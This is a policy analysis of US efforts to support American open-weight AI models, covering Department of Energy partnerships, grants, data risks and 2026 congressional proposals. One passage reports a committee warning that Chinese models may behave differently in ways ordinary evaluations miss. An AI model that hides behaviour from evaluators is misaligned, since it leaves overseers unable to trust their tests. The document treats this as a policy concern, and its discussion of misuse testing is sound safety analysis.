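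The grant is the best of these for a developer that can win it, but there are few such grants. Competing for one takes months and requires people who know how to write a research proposal. Ai2 has many such people and close ties to a university. A memorandum is much quicker to sign, but neither Reflection nor Arcee has described how the department selected the company, so other developers can't tell what they would have to do to be next. The December memoranda at least followed a public request for information.

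Companies can also enter through the Genesis Mission's research grants. The Department of Energy offered $293 million to teams working on problems such as chip design and fusion, and required large teams to include a private partner. Of the first 278 awards, more involved companies than universities, laboratories or non-profits, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. Another round in October brought the year's total to 297 awards, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

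The first 278 awards came to about $250 million, or $900,000 each on average. But they varied widely, and the largest project will receive $60 million over three years. A typical award could pay a small developer to fine-tune a model for a team of scientists but not to train a new one, particularly as the developer has to share the money with the rest of the team.

Winning teams, which come from 342 institutions, also get access to the Genesis platform, where users can choose between models through a single gateway. In the department's demonstration, a scientist picks a model and can start work without waiting for a purchase to go through, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. A place in that gateway could help a company with about 30 staff more than a memorandum would, because the company would not have to sell its model to each institution separately.

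Large companies can afford to give a lot away to gain this kind of position. In October, eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, the programme's forum for working with outside organisations. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The tools and credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value, because much of that value is what the companies would otherwise charge for their own products. Even so, OpenAI's pledge is ten times what Arcee spent on all its models in 2025.

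Arcee finds its contribution harder to bear, but it may get a lot in return. Laboratory scientists will tell it where its model fails on problems that most developers never see, and it can use what it learns in models for paying customers. The partnership may also have helped with investors. Joe Floyd, an early backer, told Mint he had repeatedly heard investors refuse to support Arcee because its success might hurt their holdings in Anthropic or OpenAI. Arcee had previously raised $50 million in total at a valuation of $240 million. Its September round, two months after the GS1 announcement, valued it at $1 billion before the new money. Interest in American open models was also rising that summer, so the partnership may have had little to do with the higher valuation.

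A company with less money than Arcee could not accept the same terms. If the Department of Energy wants several small partners, it will probably have to pay for some of the computing or lend them time on its own machines. It has funded other projects to build models and prepare data, including a Transformational AI Model Consortium, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. But Gil told FedScoop that a lack of funding was limiting the programme's impact. Both houses of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and the laboratories were running on temporary funding due to run out on 11 December.

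### Depending on one supplier

Open weights protect a laboratory from some kinds of dependence. If Arcee went out of business in 2028, the laboratories could go on using GS1, and another company could adapt it. But the laboratories would still need someone to train the next version, and few American companies publish models of this size. Having several suppliers in the gateway protects the laboratories better than relying on Arcee alone, even if some of the suppliers' models are not open.

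The developers themselves depend on Nvidia, which provides more than half of Ai2's award, is a major investor in Reflection and made the chips that Arcee used for Trinity Large. Nvidia also publishes competing models. This does not mean that it controls what these organisations do, and without its money there might be fewer American open models. But if Nvidia decided that supporting them no longer helped it to sell chips, the federal programmes could lose a large part of their resources at once. The NSF's share would keep Ai2 going for a while, but Arcee has no comparable federal funding for GS1.

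A small developer can also come to depend on the government. GS1 may take up much of Arcee's staff time and computing for months, and a change of priorities in Washington could leave the company with a model that no other customer particularly wants. Arcee has reduced this risk by basing GS1 on the next generation of Trinity, which it can also sell to banks and hospitals.

### Laboratory data in a public model

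The department has taken some precautions with the data for GS1. Material from the laboratories has to pass its release review before Arcee can use it. Outside contributors initially send only a description of their data. They keep ownership of what they share and specify how others may handle it.

Those conditions will be hard to enforce once the weights are public. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, as GLM-5.3 did with public code. If a laboratory let Arcee train on software it wanted to keep private, users might still be able to extract parts of it from GS1. Arcee would have to find such leaks before release. The safest rule is for reviewers to approve only material they would be willing to publish.

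The choice is simpler under Ai2's grant, because Ai2 publishes its training data and so has to leave out anything it can't make public. This excludes some of the most useful material, such as the logs of failed simulations that Arcee wants for GS1, which companies and laboratories rarely publish.

A collection of records could be dangerous to train on even if it contains no secrets and each record is safe to publish by itself. GS1's training is supposed to teach it the practical judgement that scientists acquire by watching experiments and programs go wrong. In most fields this judgement is harmless and valuable, for example when a model uses it to rescue a stalled battery simulation. In biology, however, a lack of such tacit knowledge is one of the things that stops novices from making weapons, which is why OpenAI tested gpt-oss for it.

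The department lists biology among the subjects for its open models, though not among the first areas for GS1. Its supply of biological data is also growing. In autumn 2026 it agreed with the National Institutes of Health and Biohub, a research organisation, to build an open collection of biological data for models that predict how cells respond to interventions. The department is putting more than $500 million into the underlying research over five years, and Biohub is investing $500 million. Most of this work is about understanding cells and disease, and making the data public should help medical research. But anyone who trains an open model on the data will have to decide which parts to leave out.

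The laboratories could be very good at making that decision. A small company usually lacks experts who can identify dangerous material, but the department employs people who know which details of biology or nuclear engineering would help someone build a weapon. A partnership could give Arcee help from experts it could not afford to hire.

Neither partner has yet said that it will use the laboratories in this way. The evaluations they describe test whether GS1 does sound scientific work, not whether someone could use it to cause harm. For a model that specialises in computer code and materials, the added danger is probably small, and an elaborate safety review might not be worth the effort. A later model trained on laboratory biology would justify a closer review. Before publishing it, the department could fine-tune a copy for misuse to see how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did with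 gpt-oss. The department would have the computers and the biologists to do this well.

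## Bills and proposals to support American open models

The Department of Energy brought Arcee and Reflection into its science programme but announced no money for either. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress and outside groups proposed other ways to help Americans who publish weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions in July. On 15 September he told Congress that the country needed more open-source AI to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). On the same day, Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supported similar calls. The initiative maintains a widely used definition of open-source software but does not develop models.

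Bessent also complained that Chinese firms distill American closed models. Releasing more American open models would not stop that, and it would give Chinese developers weights to copy as well as outputs. But it might win back American companies that now use Qwen or Kimi, which is the aim of most of the proposals. The proposals differ over who should pay.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). Dress and Whitford's *US House panel advances bills on AI, supply chains, corporate duty restrictions* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September. It then went to the full Energy and Commerce Committee and appears to have gone no further by early December.

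The bill would give the Commerce Department two main jobs, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The first is to promote the use of American open models. Commerce would identify barriers to adoption, work with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help the models compete at home and abroad. The second is to assess models from foreign adversaries and publish the results. The assessments would cover risks to personal and company data, supply chains, accuracy and censorship, safeguards against misuse, and the models' potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Commerce would also compare the foreign models with American ones on cost, capabilities, performance and how widely people use them.

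Neither job is entirely new. The AI Action Plan had already directed NTIA, part of Commerce, to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models, and CAISI already tests Chinese open models. But officials would find it harder to stop publishing the results if the law required them to publish.

Evans's office does not mention grants, computing time or government purchases. Without them, the bill would do little to change companies' existing choices. Airbnb uses Qwen because it is fast and cheap, and a Commerce Department study of barriers would not give it a cheaper American model. A public comparison might help a small developer with no advertising budget, provided its models did well, but the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking that the House committees cited in November.

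The subcommittee held a hearing on a draft of the bill on 30 June. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a policy institute, a robotics company, the US Chamber of Commerce and a scientists' federation. None came from a company that trains open language models. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness*, one lawmaker asked how China had got ahead. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that in open models it was partly because Chinese developers "had no alternative", since they could not keep up with America's closed models. If Chilson is right, the main barrier to open models in the United States is that the companies with the best models earn more by keeping them closed. The Commerce Department could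 easily identify that barrier, but the bill gives it no obvious way to remove it.

### Which models would count as American

To qualify for Commerce's support, a model would have to be open and come from American people or companies. The bill excludes models developed or made available by a covered foreign nation or an entity it controls. Evans's office mentions no limit on the developer's size, so Nvidia and Meta would qualify alongside Arcee and Ai2. Nvidia and Meta would probably gain more, since they already have the sales staff to follow up any interest Commerce generated.

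The definition seems to leave out models from friendly countries, such as those from Mistral in France and IFM in Abu Dhabi, which both publish weights. An American hospital that wanted to stop using Qwen might do well with one of these models, but Commerce would have no particular duty to promote it.

Models with mixed origins are harder to classify. Suppose a start-up in Texas fine-tunes Qwen on medical records and publishes the result. If Commerce counted the start-up as the developer, it could promote Chinese weights under an American name. If it counted Qwen's original developer instead, it would have to exclude the many American start-ups that build on Qwen. The Department of Energy faces the same question in its provenance condition and has not fully answered it either.

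### Warnings about one side

The weapons assessment is the most useful part of the bill, but it would apply only to foreign models. Evans's office mentions guardrails to protect consumers but does not describe any safety test that an American model would have to pass. Commerce might therefore warn that a Chinese model gave dangerous help with biology while promoting an American model that gave just as much. A company reading the warning would not learn whether switching to the American model reduced the danger.

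Some of the risks depend on where a model comes from. A Chinese developer has to follow Beijing's censorship rules, and one that hosts its own model may be able to see customers' data. The risk of misuse doesn't depend on origin, because a criminal who downloads a model that can build browser attacks gets the same help whether its developer is in Beijing or California. The Commerce Department could apply the tests for weapons and hacking to every open model above some level of ability, and limit the assessments of censorship and foreign control to Chinese ones.

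*GT Voice: Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill's supporters of a double standard, because Commerce would have to regularly publicise the risks of foreign models while promoting American ones. The newspaper has an obvious interest in defending Chinese developers. The article does not discuss the censorship and data risks that might justify some difference in treatment, but its complaint is fair with respect to misuse.

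### Building an alternative and barring Chinese models

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models that goes well beyond Evans's bill. Its recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative; knowing which models are running; sharing information about threats and strengthening defences; penalising illicit extraction (the committees' term for improper distillation); and setting lasting rules with allies. Building the alternative takes up about one page of the eleven, while threats and defences take up five. Page counts are a crude guide to priorities, but one page is a small share given the committees' own finding that America lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price buyers want.

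The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. This would cost the government little at first because contractors would pay to replace the models, though they would probably pass some of that expense on through higher prices.

A bar on Chinese models removes one competitor but does not direct customers to any particular replacement. A contractor that switched to Claude, for example, would help Anthropic rather than an American developer of open models. Arcee might win some of the contracts, but it would be bidding against the largest laboratories as well as Nvidia and Meta. If Congress wanted the bar to support American open models, it would also have to fund some or ask agencies to buy them where they were good enough.

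A contractor can obey such a ban only if it knows which models its suppliers use. The heading "Know What Is Running" makes sense after Composer 2. Keeping track would burden small software companies, but they would have to do it only for the parts of a product that use AI. Agencies could make it easier by accepting a simple declaration of the base model and its version.

The committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is their best argument for a ban, because nobody can rely on a test to clear a model if the test may miss the problem. The argument is more persuasive for a model that controls part of a power grid than for one that sorts an agency's parking permits. It also supports preferring fully open models in the most sensitive jobs, because investigators could search the training data when a model did something odd. An American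 model released with only its weights would be more trustworthy than a Chinese one mainly because of who made it.

Representative Bill Huizenga has introduced a bill similar to the recommendation on illicit extraction, co-sponsored by John Moolenaar, the chairman of the Select Committee on China. It would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and to consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The bill could help Arcee slightly by weakening rivals that ignore terms of use Arcee obeys. But Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3, as the committees point out, and Americans could still download the model.

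### Antitrust protection in exchange for weights

On 23 October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer. The large laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, or protection from liability, under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, so that they can work together against security threats such as theft and distillation. The paper proposes that a laboratory claiming this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent evaluation of its risks.

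Gupta and colleagues argue that American developers often choose Chinese models because American companies publish weights irregularly, so nobody can plan around the next release. OpenAI, for instance, let six years pass between GPT-2 and gpt-oss. The irregularity matters more to a company like Anysphere, which has done a lot of its own training on one base model, than to DoorDash, which can switch easily. Gupta and colleagues also write that Chinese models win largely on price, and a regular release schedule would not lower prices by itself. It could help if the published models are good, because American hosts would then compete to sell access to them.

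The length of the delay before publication would decide much of this. Suppose Anthropic had joined and published every model a fixed time after announcing it. GLM-5.2 roughly equalled Opus 4.6 at hacking, and GLM-5.3 roughly equalled Mythos Preview at attacking browsers, so the results would have been:

| Delay | Opus 4.6, from February 2026 | Mythos Preview, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | May, a month before GLM-5.2 | July, a month before GLM-5.3 |
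| 6 months | August, two months after GLM-5.2 | October, two months after GLM-5.3 |
| 12 months | February 2027, eight months after GLM-5.2 | April 2027, eight months after GLM-5.3 |

A one-year delay would give companies models well behind the Chinese ones they could already download, at least for this kind of work. With a three-month delay, the American models would arrive first, but Anthropic would have put Mythos Preview's abilities in attackers' hands before any Chinese developer did, and before many defenders had finished their repairs. A six-month delay looks like the best of the three. The added risk from hacking would be fairly small by then, because people could already download something similar, and a slightly older American model might still appeal to a bank that did not want a Chinese one. This comparison does not cover biology, where GLM-5.3 may not have caught up.

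The independent tests are therefore essential, and they should include copies of the model that the testers have fine-tuned for misuse. The exchange is the only main proposal that requires an American model to pass a safety test before release.

The tests could also give a laboratory that preferred to keep its models closed an incentive to fail them, since it would keep its antitrust protection without having to publish anything. Congress could prevent this by requiring a laboratory whose model failed to submit an older or weaker version, and by suspending its protection if it did not.

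Laboratories would also have to want the safe harbour enough to give up their weights for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information to detect distillation in April, according to The Straits Times, so the lack of a safe harbour has not stopped them altogether. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act already shields companies from antitrust enforcement when they work together on cybersecurity. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would extend it to 2035 and cover AI-related threats, according to the Cato Institute. If Congress gave laboratories most of the protection they wanted this way, they would have little reason to give up their weights for the rest.

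OpenAI and Google might accept the exchange anyway, because they already publish some models. Anthropic would lose more, because it earns its money from closed models. A voluntary exchange could easily reward the companies that had already planned to publish without changing what the others do.

### Helped or crowded out

Under the exchange, start-ups that build products on other people's models would get a regular supply of American base models without paying to train them, and could sell to customers who refuse Chinese technology.

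Arcee would be much worse off. It trains its own base models and sells them partly as an American alternative to Chinese ones. If OpenAI and Anthropic regularly published strong models for free, Arcee would have to compete with companies whose costs it could never match. It could stop training base models and specialise in adapting theirs, as Anysphere did with Kimi. That might be a good business, but the country would then have fewer organisations that know how to train a large model from scratch, and its supply of American weights would depend on laboratories that had needed persuading to publish them.

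Ai2 would lose less, because the laboratories would publish their weights but presumably not their training data. Researchers who want to trace what a model learned, and when, would still need models like Olmicro.

The cooperation could also hurt small companies. If three laboratories share lists of suspected distillers, a start-up that one of them flags by mistake may lose access to all three. Antitrust law is one of the few protections a small customer has when its largest suppliers act together. Congress could limit the safe harbour to sharing evidence of attacks, give customers a way to appeal, and let smaller developers join the sharing on equal terms. These developers already publish their weights, so they would give up nothing new in return, but they would need help paying for the independent tests.

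The exchange would probably help users of open models more than it would help small companies that train them, such as Arcee. It might still be worthwhile, because there are far more users.

The June draft would also give some defenders access to strong models without requiring the weights to be published. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI companies would have to give developers of open-source software access to advanced models that can find and fix flaws. Cato reports that the requirement would apply to large frontier developers and cover maintainers of critical, widely used software. This is closer to Project Glasswing than to open weights. The draft would also create grants for this work. In that respect it would suit maintainers better than the exchange, because they need money and time as well as a model.

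### What industry asked for in December

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, which it said benefit businesses in many sectors, partly by lowering costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2 December 2026).

Preserving access costs the government nothing and would not require any company to change what it does. It would also protect the use of Chinese models, even if the alliance does not say so, because these account for much of the saving. Global Times, citing the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that open-weight models handled 54% of the text passing through Vercel's AI service on 25 August and a record 62% on 22 August, mainly because of several Chinese models. Vercel's customers may be more willing than most to try a cheap model, but a broad congressional ban on Chinese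 models would still raise costs for at least some of the businesses the alliance has in mind.

Smaller developers seem to have made no detailed legislative proposal of their own. Arcee signed the July industry letter, but the letter's requests were vague. This is a gap because the companies that drafted the requests for everyone include some of Arcee's main competitors. A company of about 30 people would struggle to employ a lobbyist in Washington, but it could tell Congress which tests it cannot afford and how many chip-hours it needs.

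Two other bills, including the CREATE AI Act, would help some smaller developers more concretely. The House Science Committee passed the act as part of a package listed in the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The act would write NAIRR, the shared computing programme for researchers, into law. Ai2 could benefit, but Arcee might not if the NAIRR pilot's limits on companies stayed in place.

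The other bill would have the Federal Trade Commission require developers to disclose how they built their models, including summaries of their training data. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* reports that it exempts "fully open-source" models and gives small and new businesses a three-month grace period and help with compliance. Ai2 would probably be exempt. Arcee would have to follow the rules if it published only weights, so the bill might persuade a few developers to publish their data too. Avoiding the paperwork is unlikely to persuade a company whose data is valuable or whose right to publish it is uncertain.

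The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who pays | Who qualifies | Safety condition for American models | Likely change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Commerce | American open models, whatever the developer's size | No test described | Some buyers look at American models |
| Bar on Chinese models in federal contracts | Contractors, then the government through higher prices | Other suppliers, open or closed | None from the bar itself | Contractors replace Chinese models, often with closed ones |
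| Antitrust exchange | Large laboratories, through lost sales | Laboratories that claim the protection | Independent tests before release | More regular releases, if laboratories join |
| Business Software Alliance appeal | Nobody new | Existing users | None reported | Companies keep using the models they have |
| CREATE AI Act | Taxpayers and companies that donate resources | Mainly researchers and non-profits | None from the computing grant itself | More research on open models |

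Only the last of these proposals would give public resources directly to people who train models, and it would mostly support experiments. None would cover the cost of training a large open model or of testing one properly for misuse.

### What happens to the bills in January

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Saxena reports that, as of 17 September, Representative Jay Obernolte still hoped to combine the pieces of the Great American AI Act into one bill for a vote in December. By 5 December, very little time remained for that, or for the full committee and both houses to pass Evans's bill and the president to sign it.

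Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Evans's bill would need changes to win their support. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, objected to two "partisan" bills on AI and quantum competitiveness because of their vague language and the open-ended authority they gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (*Pallone Opening Remarks at Subcommittee Markup of 12 Bills*, 2026). He did not name Evans's bill, but it is the only one on AI competitiveness in House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026). His objections may matter a great deal, because a party's senior member on a committee usually becomes its chair when the party wins the House.

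These objections would not be hard to meet. Pallone said he wanted a compromise, and a new version of the bill could define qualifying models more precisely, list what the Commerce Department may do, and apply the weapons tests to American models as well.

The House committees' recommendations do not expire, because they are advice rather than a bill, but Republicans will lose the chairs of both committees. Concern about Chinese technology is common in both parties, so a ban on Chinese models in federal contracts could well survive, though it is less clear who would write it. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. A bill on open models could cover commerce, science, security and antitrust, and so go through several committees.

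Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes, and President Trump could still veto the bill. The antitrust exchange may face the most resistance, because many Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies and will not readily give the largest ones legal protection. If they did consider it, they would be in a good position to ask for a shorter release schedule or stricter tests in return.
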